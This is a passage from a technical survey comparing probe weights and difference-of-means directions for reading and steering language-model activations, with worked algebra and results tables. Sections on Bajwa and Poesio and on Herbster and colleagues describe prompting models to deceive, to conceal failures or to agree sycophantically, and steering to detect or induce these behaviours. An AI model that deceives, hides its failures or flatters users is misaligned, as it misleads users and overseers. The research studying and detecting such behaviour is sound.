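The second coordinate, x₂, has the same average in both classes, but the best classifier gives it almost as much weight as x₁ because it helps to estimate the noise in x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are both high, noise has probably raised both, and subtracting 0.9x₂ removes most of it from x₁. For Gaussian classes, the averages are one standard deviation apart along x₁ alone, which gives an AUROC of 0.76, and 2.3 standard deviations apart along x₁ − 0.9x₂, which gives an AUROC of 0.95.

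We can now steer with either direction, scaling each edit so that it raises the classifier's score by the difference between the two classes' average scores. The edit along the difference of means adds (1, 0), while the edit along w adds (0.55, −0.50). The edit along w therefore moves the first coordinate, x₁, only 55% of the way from one class average to the other, and it lowers the second, x₂, by half a standard deviation. If a later layer uses x₁ for truth and x₂ for something unrelated, such as the text's formality, the edit along w produces about half of the intended change and adds an unwanted one.

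However, the algebra does not guarantee that the difference of means steers better. Later layers might also compute x₁ − 0.9x₂ to cancel the same noise. Both edits would then affect those layers equally, but the edit along w would change the activation less, with length 0.74 instead of 1. Only experiments on real networks can show which case is more common.

### Classifier weights are not a map of the signal

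Neuroscientists had the same problem with classifiers fitted to brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against the common assumption that a large weight marks a place where the brain signal is strong. If one measurement channel picks up the signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), equally large in magnitude even though the second channel contains no signal. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them carries the signal.

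The uninformative channel can get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2). The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel, 0.04 with the second, and 0.92 with the weighted sum.

Haufe and colleagues separate forward models, which describe how a signal produces the measurements, from backward models, which recover the signal from the measurements. A probe is a backward model. Steering needs something closer to a forward model, because the aim is to reproduce how an activation changes when the property changes. For linear models there is a conversion from one to the other. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, Σₓ, gives a pattern

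a ∝ Σₓw

that shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, for the same reason. If w is the discriminant direction for two classes, the covariance undoes the inverse covariance and the pattern points along the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, it turns (1, −0.9) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

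### Choosing heads with probes and directions with averages

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of classifying and steering directions in a language model. They wanted LLaMA-7B to give more truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They worked on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each head, they trained a logistic probe to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%.

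They then steered only the heads with the highest validation accuracy, 48 of them in the main setting. At every generated token, they added ασv to each selected head's output, where v is the chosen direction and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. They searched for the best α separately for each kind of direction.

| Direction | Best α | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Change in predictions |
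|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far steering moved the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

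The difference of means added 11.8 points to the main score and the probe weights added 4.3, but the difference of means also disturbed the model more. Part of the difference may come from the scaling, since σ is small along a direction that cancels noise. In the two-coordinate example, the same α would push more than twice as far along the difference of means as along w. Tuning α separately should compensate for the scaling if the search covered large enough values. Li and colleagues also report that the model tolerated stronger pushes along the difference of means.

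Probe accuracy was still useful for choosing where to steer. The best method used it to pick the heads, then took the steering direction from the class averages. Steering every head scored only 35.4%. Picking individual entries by the size of their weights in one large probe scored 39.2% and disturbed the predictions much more than picking whole heads by accuracy (1.95 against 0.27).

### Turning false statements into true ones

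Marks and Tegmark measured how truth directions affect a model's own judgement of whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B prompts with labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. This statement is: TRUE", followed by a new statement for the model to label. They edited the residual stream near the end of the new statement. Earlier experiments, in which they copied activations from one prompt to another, had indicated that information about the whole statement collects there and affects the label.

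They scaled every direction as in the two-coordinate example, so that by the probe's own reckoning the edit turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let PD be the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE, averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect of an edit on false statements is

NIE = (PD_edited − PD_false) / (PD_true − PD_false)

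The table shows the effect of using probes fitted on other kinds of statement to edit statements about Spanish words. A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means that after the edit the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

| Statements used for fitting | 13B, logistic | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
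| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Averaged over edits from false to true and from true to false, the difference-of-means direction had the largest effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and truth dataset. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy would not have predicted this. The advantage was much smaller in the larger model, which has 70B parameters. For its edits from true to false, the logistic direction fitted on cities did slightly better than the difference of means (0.99 against 0.89), and most directions came close to a full reversal.

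The explanation in *The Geometry of Truth* matches the noise-cancelling account. Suppose the network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. The unrelated feature then interferes with a readout along the truth direction, so logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature. The tilt helps classify new statements of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark use Σ⁻¹d for that purpose. For other kinds of statements, they drop the Σ⁻¹ correction because it depends on how features varied together in the original data.

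Marks and Tegmark's results show that the training examples matter as well as the estimator. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. They could not explain this.

The last row of the table comes from a dataset of text with likely or unlikely final words, rather than true or false statements. Probes fitted on this dataset performed worse than chance on some truth datasets, yet the difference-of-means direction from it had an effect of 0.70. This effect may arise because truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. A large effect on TRUE and FALSE answers therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth.

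### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy on one model

These results, and others on deception and high-stakes conversations, suggest a general rule that logistic regression gives the best classifier and the difference of means gives the best steering direction. But the evidence came from different models, behaviours and measures. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested the rule for three behaviours on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

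The deception examples used 306 true facts, each missing its last five words and placed after a system prompt that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The probes used only the tokens of the unfinished fact, which were the same in both cases. The high-stakes examples were synthetic user messages about either serious situations, such as a dam that might fail, or everyday ones, such as designing a park. In the sycophancy examples, a professor stated a belief and asked for the assistant's view, and the assistant either agreed with a false claim or told the truth. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor was right and the assistant agreed, so agreement alone did not determine the label.

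Each text has many tokens, and a probe must pool them into one score. Bajwa and Poesio tried the last token, the mean over tokens, and learned attention, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Learned attention works only with a trained classifier, so they tested five probes. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, AUROC ranged from 0.885 to 1.000. The next table gives AUROC on data of a different kind: scenarios in which an assistant or a character has a reason to lie, real conversations, and claims about arithmetic.

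| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, learned attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression has the best score for deception and high stakes, and the difference of means has the best score for sycophancy. Much of this difference is due to the choice of pooling. Logistic regression leads for all three behaviours with mean pooling, while the difference of means leads for all three with last-token pooling, though by only 0.001 for high stakes. Logistic regression's overall lead for deception is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals of the top two probes overlap. On AI Liar, the smaller of the two deception test sets, the difference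 of means with mean pooling scored highest, at 0.992.

For steering, Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 moved the average negative activation to the average positive one. They edited the tokens of a transcript without the behaviour, asked the model whether the behaviour was present, and computed the same normalised effect as Marks and Tegmark, from YES and NO answers. These are the effects at a coefficient of 2, on the unfamiliar data:

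| Test set | Difference of means, mean | Logistic, mean | Logistic, learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (AI Liar) | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Deception (Roleplaying) | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | 0.40 | within 0.07 of 0 | 0.77 |

The difference of means steered best for deception and high stakes, although its effect on AI Liar was tiny. For sycophancy, the learned-attention direction worked best, and the difference of means was erratic, with an effect of −0.92 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.40 at a coefficient of 2.

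Pooling may also explain this reversal. The sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the final word or number. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that difference, while learned attention can concentrate on the token that differs. The probe that detected sycophancy best used the difference of means at the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. They acknowledge that the sycophancy exception may therefore reflect the data and the available directions more than the estimators.

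### What the model reports and what it writes

The last table shows how steering changed the model's judgement of a transcript. Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write its own replies, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. They used 24 replies for each direction and coefficient.

On unfamiliar data, steering hardly changed the model's replies. In the high-stakes conversations, steering along the difference of means shifted the model's judgement by more than the full gap between the classes, but raised the rating of its replies only from 1.67 to 2.38. The replies matched the judgement better on familiar high-stakes prompts, where the same direction raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54 and the two logistic directions raised it to about 5.3.

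For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. At a coefficient of 1 on the arithmetic claims, the difference of means made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, but raised the sycophancy rating of its own replies from 1.04 to 9.42. No other direction made the replies much more sycophantic, but this edit also lowered their coherence rating from 8.17 to 4.17, and at a coefficient of 2 both ratings fell to the minimum of 1. The best direction for steering sycophancy therefore depends on whether one measures the model's judgement or its text, and on how much loss of coherence one accepts.

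Bajwa and Poesio did not check the ratings against human judgements. They tested only whether steering can induce a behaviour, whereas most safety applications need to suppress one. They also did not rule out that the sycophancy probes partly detect repetition, since sycophantic and honest agreement both repeat the user's claim.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

A researcher who steers must also choose a layer, which need not be the one where the probe is most accurate. Bajwa and Poesio picked the reading layer by AUROC on the training data and, separately, the steering block by the summed effect of five neighbouring layers.

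| Behaviour | Reading layer (of 32) | Steering block |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The reading and steering layers were both selected using the difference of means with mean pooling, so the logistic probes were tested at layers chosen for a different estimator. Bajwa and Poesio call this a mild bias. It affects the comparison of estimators more than the gap between reading and steering layers, because the same estimator was used for both layers.

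Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied this gap in three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images in one residual stream. They fitted probes for five emotions at every layer, and scored them by how well those fitted on sound or images worked on text. They steered with the difference between the mean activations for emotional and neutral examples, after removing the two directions in which the data varied most. A separate classifier measured the emotion in the generated text.

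| Model | Layers | Best reading layer | Best steering layer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect. Before the experiments, Wang and colleagues decided to count reading and steering as separate if probe accuracy and steering effect peaked at least five layers apart, or if their correlation was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. Layers that are easier to read therefore tend to steer better, even though the best layer for reading is not the best for steering.

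The headline figure of a 26-fold gap in Qwen2.5-Omni overstates the effect of choosing the right layer, because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering towards joy at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the measured probability of joy by 0.549, while steering at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.313), about seven times the effect at layer 27. Neither ratio is reliable, because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from that of a random direction (0.019), and small errors in a number so close to zero change the ratio greatly. It is safer to conclude that steering at layer 27 had no measurable effect.

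There is a simple reason for that. Wang and colleagues count layers from zero, so layer 27 is the last one, and no later layer can process the edited activation. Useful steering requires a layer where the network has already computed the property and where enough layers remain to act on it. They expressed this idea as

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

where L_max is the last layer, θ is a minimum probe accuracy and τ is a minimum number of remaining layers. They chose θ and τ separately for each model to predict its steering peak. The formula gave layer 20 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which is exactly right, and layer 16 for Phi-4-Multimodal, one layer too late. With two free parameters for each peak, these successes are weak support. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 it gave layer 10, nine layers too early. Steering four layers of that model towards joy had no clear effect either (0.022, with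 an interval that includes zero), so its best steering layer may not mean much.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. The first layer where accuracy levels off would therefore have been a much better guess for where to steer than the layer with the highest accuracy. The same is true for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20 and the steering block began at layer 11. But this shortcut fails in MiniCPM-o-4.5, where steering worked best nine layers after the probe's accuracy peaked, so the only dependable method is to steer at many layers and measure the results on validation data.

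### When the two directions agree

The discriminant direction Σ⁻¹d points the same way as d exactly when d is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying d by Σ only changes its length. This holds if the noise has the same variance in every direction, but it can also hold when the noise is strongly correlated. With correlation 0.9 and class averages that differ by (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), Σ⁻¹d is proportional to (1, 1), because neither coordinate is pure noise that the classifier could subtract from the other. A strong ridge penalty also tends to pull a logistic probe towards the difference of means.

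The two directions can nearly agree in large models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine of the angle between them for honesty and for compassion. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over layers, it was 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Qwen3.6-27B it was 0.98 for compassion but only 0.80 for honesty. For comparison, the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) is 0.74.

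Herbster and colleagues attribute the exception to overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen3.6-27B. Logistic regression gains accuracy by rotating its boundary away from the difference of means when classes overlap, but has less to gain when they are far apart. Dataset size probably matters too. They fitted each penalised probe on averaged activations from just 50 scenarios, which give a classifier with thousands of weights little information about which noise to cancel.

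Herbster and colleagues steered well with the logistic direction. Under a system prompt that told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to conceal its failures, adding a fixed multiple of the direction raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable to the difference of means when the classes are hard to separate, but they did not compare the two for steering. The two directions differ most in such cases, and the results from LLaMA-2-13B favour the difference of means there.

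At the other extreme, the best classifier can be almost perpendicular to the difference of means. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt and a user message with conflicting instructions, such as to reply in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain text. They fitted probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. The discriminant direction reached 97% balanced accuracy, logistic regression 92% and the difference of means 81%, each at its best layer. Predicting from only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts gave 80%. The average cosine between the discriminant direction and the difference of means was 0.02.

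The discriminant direction was the best classifier but steered poorly. At layer 12, it raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. It is an extreme case of noise cancelling because Balp-Straffon and colleagues computed the inverse covariance with almost no regularisation, which can put very large weights on directions along which the activations hardly vary.

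Balp-Straffon and colleagues succeeded in steering when they fitted a separate logistic probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. The average raised the share to 0.530 at its best strength. At a somewhat lower strength it gave 0.395, while the four directions used one at a time gave between 0.11 and 0.26. Perhaps the noise that each probe learned to cancel was specific to its own conflict and partly averaged out, leaving what the four directions had in common. The average had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment. The paper did not test steering with the difference of means, so it is unknown whether that direction, the weakest of the three readers, would have steered best.

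## How the penalty on probe weights changes what a direction can edit

The discriminant direction that Balp-Straffon and colleagues computed with almost no regularisation classified well but was poor at steering the network. A ridge penalty shrinks the kind of weight that causes this problem, so its strength should affect how well a probe direction edits the network. Emneby and colleagues tested this with regression probes, which predict a quantity rather than a class. Probes trained without a penalty had the lowest prediction error, but edits along their directions did almost nothing. With a suitable penalty, the probes predicted less accurately, but their edits came much closer to the intended result.

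### Intervention faithfulness

To test an edit, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with. Let f be the quantity that the probe predicts, and let g(f) be the correct output for that value. If the researcher edits the activation to raise f by δ, the network should then output g(f + δ). Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that this happens, and measure the shortfall with the intervention loss, which is the average of

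‖ỹ − g(f + δ)‖²

where ỹ is the network's output after the edit.

The intervention loss is a stricter test than asking whether an edit has any effect. If the decades of the twentieth century are numbered from 0 to 9, a swap meant to move a person's birth from the 1920s to the 1980s has a target of 8. If the model still answers 2, the squared error is (8 − 2)² = 36. If it answers 5, the edit had a clear effect, but the squared error is still 9. The intervention loss is also separate from the probe loss, the mean squared error of the probe's own predictions. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of seven ways to find a direction for a linguistic feature, likewise scores directions by the effect of swapping values along them.

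### Why an unpenalised probe favours directions that barely vary

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in terms of principal components. These are perpendicular directions in activation space, chosen so that the activations' coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. Subtract the averages from the activations and the target, and let zᵢⱼ be the coordinate of example j along component i. Ridge regression then minimises

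Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, all the terms that contain two different weights add up to zero. Each weight therefore has its own small problem, and setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n gives the weight on one component:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so a tiny covariance can produce a large weight if the variance is even smaller.

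Suppose the target has variance 1 and the activations have two components:

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |

Component A explains 25% of the target's variance and B explains 1%, where each share is the component's squared covariance with the target divided by the component's variance. Yet without a penalty, B has 99.9% of the squared weight, so the probe direction points almost exactly along B. The penalty leaves A's weight nearly unchanged and divides B's by about a thousand, while the share of the target's variance that the probe explains falls only from 26% to 25%.

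Suppose the later layers use A and ignore B. Take a base input one standard deviation below average on both components, at (−2, −0.01), and a source input one standard deviation above average, at (2, 0.01). Swapping in the source's value should move A by 4. The swap moves A by 0.003 along the unpenalised direction and by 3.99 along the ridge direction. It also pushes B far outside its usual range, by 0.12 and 0.16 respectively, but this does no harm because the later layers ignore B.

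A component can get a large weight even if it has no real relation to the target. In a sample of n examples, chance alone gives such a component a covariance of about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance gives a typical unpenalised weight of

σ_f / (σ_z √n)

which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. With 8,000 examples, a component as quiet as B would typically get a weight of about 1.1 from chance alone, more than four times A's weight. With λ/n = 0.1 it would get about 0.001.

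Statisticians have known about this instability for decades, and usually worry about it because chance covariances make predictions worse on new data. But B's covariance of 0.001 is about nine times what chance would produce with 8,000 examples, so it would appear in new data too. A probe that used it would predict slightly better on held-out examples, so testing on them can't reveal that the network ignores B.

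At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes λ/n much larger than any of the variances, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a two-class label coded 0 and 1, the covariance vector points along the difference of means, while unpenalized least squares gives the discriminant direction. The best direction for editing could lie anywhere between these two, so a researcher has to find it by experiment.

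### A small transformer and a model that knows birth years

Emneby and colleagues needed networks for which they could work out the correct output after an edit. They took the first from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). It is a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a letter at each step. This process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. An ideal observer cannot see the current state but can calculate the probability of each state from the letters so far. These three probabilities, called the belief state, determine the best possible prediction of the next letter.

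Shai and colleagues used regression without a penalty to recover the belief state from the transformer's 64-entry residual stream. The recovered beliefs formed the fractal pattern that theory predicts. The result also held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. They did not edit the network along the directions they found.

For the edits, Emneby and colleagues computed activations for all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight letters and weighted each by its probability, so the dataset has no sampling noise. They then steered the network from three starting beliefs towards 496 target beliefs and compared its next-letter predictions with the correct ones.

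The second network was Llama-2-7B, with birth years as the target. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already edited birth years in Llama 2 models. They used partial least squares, a form of regression that picks directions by their covariance with the target. Edits of varying strength along one such direction changed the 13B model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year (actually 1902) to values from 1880 to 2012. A direction that can be used to edit birth years therefore very probably exists in the 7B model too, so if a probe's edits fail there, the probe is the more likely cause.

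Emneby and colleagues fitted their probes on 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, using the layer-8 activation at the last token of each name. The prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. They calculated an expected decade by averaging the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. After swapping in a value from another person, they measured how far the expected decade was from the other person's true decade.

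### Distributed Alignment Search

Both test cases also needed a direction that did not come from a probe, as a standard for comparison. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a method for finding one, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction and replaces the value along it in a base input's activations with the value from a source input's activations. It then compares the network's output with what the output should be if only the chosen variable had changed, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS therefore selects a direction purely by the effect of editing along it, without trying to predict the variable from the activations.

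Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Copying one hidden unit's value from another run gives the wrong answer in some cases. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees first makes each coordinate match one input, and swapping a coordinate then always gives the right answer.

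DAS can find directions that control a network's output for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Geiger and colleagues also ran it on networks with random weights that performed at chance. It failed on small networks, but it increasingly controlled the output once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input, because a layer that large contains many random mechanisms for DAS to select from. A successful DAS direction is therefore good evidence of what an edit can do, but weaker evidence of how the network normally computes its answer.

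### What the penalty changed

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes at about a dozen penalty strengths and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. The table compares that probe with the unpenalised probe and DAS. DAS is not a probe, so its probe loss is that of a linear readout fitted along its direction. For the small transformer, beliefs have two degrees of freedom, so each method gives a plane instead of a direction. The angle in the table is then the larger of the two angles between planes.

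| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | No penalty | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
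| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, the unpenalised probe predicted best but edited worst. Its intervention loss on Llama-2-7B was 13.7, the same as leaving the activations unedited. Compared with the unpenalised probe, the best ridge probe roughly halved the loss on Llama-2-7B and cut it by a factor of about 110 on the small transformer.

The angles are informative because DAS used gradient descent to minimise the intervention loss, while each ridge probe minimised prediction error plus a penalty. For the ridge probes, interventions served only to choose among a dozen finished probes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 26° is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

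On Llama-2-7B, the best penalty corresponds to λ/n = 1.25. At that strength, a component with variance 4 keeps 76% of its unpenalised weight, and a component with variance 0.02 keeps under 2%. Most of the components that the penalty suppresses could be unrelated to birth year, because all but 120 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. About 11 would fall outside that range by chance, so some of the 120 do carry information about birth year.

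Emneby and colleagues also tested each component separately by swapping values along it. The unpenalised probes put most of their weight on components that hardly affected the output, while the ridge probes put most of theirs on components with strong effects. On the small transformer, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be partly rounding error, so some of the failure on this network could be numerical.

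Several components that have no effect alone might still have one in combination. To check, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for an effective direction among only the components with the largest unpenalised weights. They found none on either network. The check is less complete for Llama-2-7B, where the 100 components searched held 34.8% of the squared weight, than for the small transformer, where the seven searched held over 99.9%.

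The best ridge direction on Llama-2-7B gives little weight to the top component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along that direction. The penalty therefore did not work simply by picking the directions that vary most. Raising λ further made the edits worse again, and on Llama-2-7B it also moved the probe direction away from the DAS direction. The size of the top component may explain this. With 8,000 examples, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.011, which gives a component that large a covariance of 1.8 with the target. That is more than the covariance of 1 for a component with variance 4 and a real correlation of 0.5. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so chance correlations with the largest components can outweigh real ones. For birth years, the best editing direction lay between the unpenalised probe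 and the regression counterpart of the difference of means.

### Held-out error gives a warning on one network only

Emneby and colleagues computed the probe losses in the table on the fitting data, but they also refitted the probes on 80% of the data and scored them on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 on the fitting data and 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's error was 0.27 and 0.28. Anyone who checked held-out error would have rejected the unpenalised probe.

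On the small transformer, the same check would select the wrong probe for editing. The unpenalised probe had a held-out error of 0.00043, while the ridge probe's was more than ten times as large, at 0.0049. Yet edits along the unpenalised direction still had no effect. The covariances that this probe uses recur in new sequences, so using them lowers its error on a validation set, just as using component B would.

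Even on Llama-2-7B, held-out error gave a warning about the unpenalised probe only because there was so little data. In textbook theory, an unpenalised fit with d weights and n examples has an error of about s(1 − d/n) on the fitting data and s/(1 − d/n) on new data, where s is the error of the best possible linear readout. The error of 0.067 on all 8,000 prompts implies that s is about 0.14. For a fit on 6,400 prompts, the formulas then give 0.05 and 0.38, which match the measured values. With 20,000 prompts, the held-out error would be about 0.17, well below the ridge probe's 0.28, so held-out error would favour the unpenalised probe on this model too. Its edits might also improve with more data, since weights that come from chance shrink, but nobody has tested this.

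Validation accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose a probe for editing. It can rule out an overfitted probe, as it did on Llama-2-7B, but picking the best penalty is harder. Emneby and colleagues do not report which penalty gave the lowest held-out error.

Causal statistics has the same problem. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) simulates estimating causal effects from data with a confounded direction, one that helps prediction but distorts the causal estimate. Cross-validation on held-out predictions put little or no penalty on that direction. Compared with choosing the penalty to minimize causal error, this made the causal error several times larger with an ordinary ridge penalty and hundreds of times larger with a penalty aimed at the confounded direction.

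### RAPTOR and penalties tuned by accuracy

It is still natural to choose the penalty by validation accuracy, and *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for probes meant for steering. Its method, also called RAPTOR, is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty. For each layer, it tries 100 penalty strengths and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy.

A logistic probe also needs a penalty when a linear boundary separates the two classes of training examples perfectly. Without a penalty, logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up all the weights together always lowers the loss further. Gao and colleagues found that such a boundary existed in 152 of the 168 layers they checked.

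Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR on six language models and six datasets. Its accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6%, about 3 points above the same probe with a fixed weak penalty and 4 points above a classifier based on the difference of means. They also refitted each direction 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time, and measured the average cosine similarity between the refitted directions. The median across settings was 0.90 for RAPTOR, 0.81 for the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the difference of means. A stable direction is useful for steering, but its stability doesn't show that the network uses it.

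The main steering result of Gao and colleagues is a 100% success rate in all eight settings. They counted an edit as successful if it pushed the probe's own probability above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and they calculated the size of each edit to reach exactly that target. Any probe direction would therefore score 100% by construction, including one that the network ignores.

A separate test on movie reviews gives better evidence. A language model rated how strongly each text expressed the intended sentiment, from 1 to 10, without being told which method had produced it. The average rating was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with a rival method called Gaussian Concept Subspace and 2.88 with RAPTOR, across the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced valid text. RAPTOR's direction therefore affects the output, though modestly for an edit that brings the probe's predicted probability for the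 target class close to 1. Gao and colleagues did not compare the steering effects of different penalties, so the test can't show whether choosing the penalty by validation accuracy gave a good one for steering.

The mathematical analysis assumes that every direction in activation space has the same variance. Under this assumption, the penalty affects accuracy only by changing the ratio between the part of the probe direction that lies along the true direction and the part perpendicular to it. This ratio also determines the angle between the two directions, so the most accurate probe is also the best aligned. In real activations from Llama-2-7B, however, the components' variances range from 25,570 down to about 0.02 or less, and a probe can gain accuracy from directions with hardly any variance.

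RAPTOR standardises each entry of the activation before fitting, which equalises the variance of the entries but not of the principal components. As the penalty grows, the standardised weights become proportional to dᵢ/σᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference of means for entry i and σᵢ is the entry's standard deviation. Converting the weights back to raw units gives dᵢ/σᵢ², so an entry that barely varies can keep a large weight relative to the others however strong the penalty is. Researchers who want the protection that Emneby and colleagues describe should apply the penalty to centred but not standardised activations.

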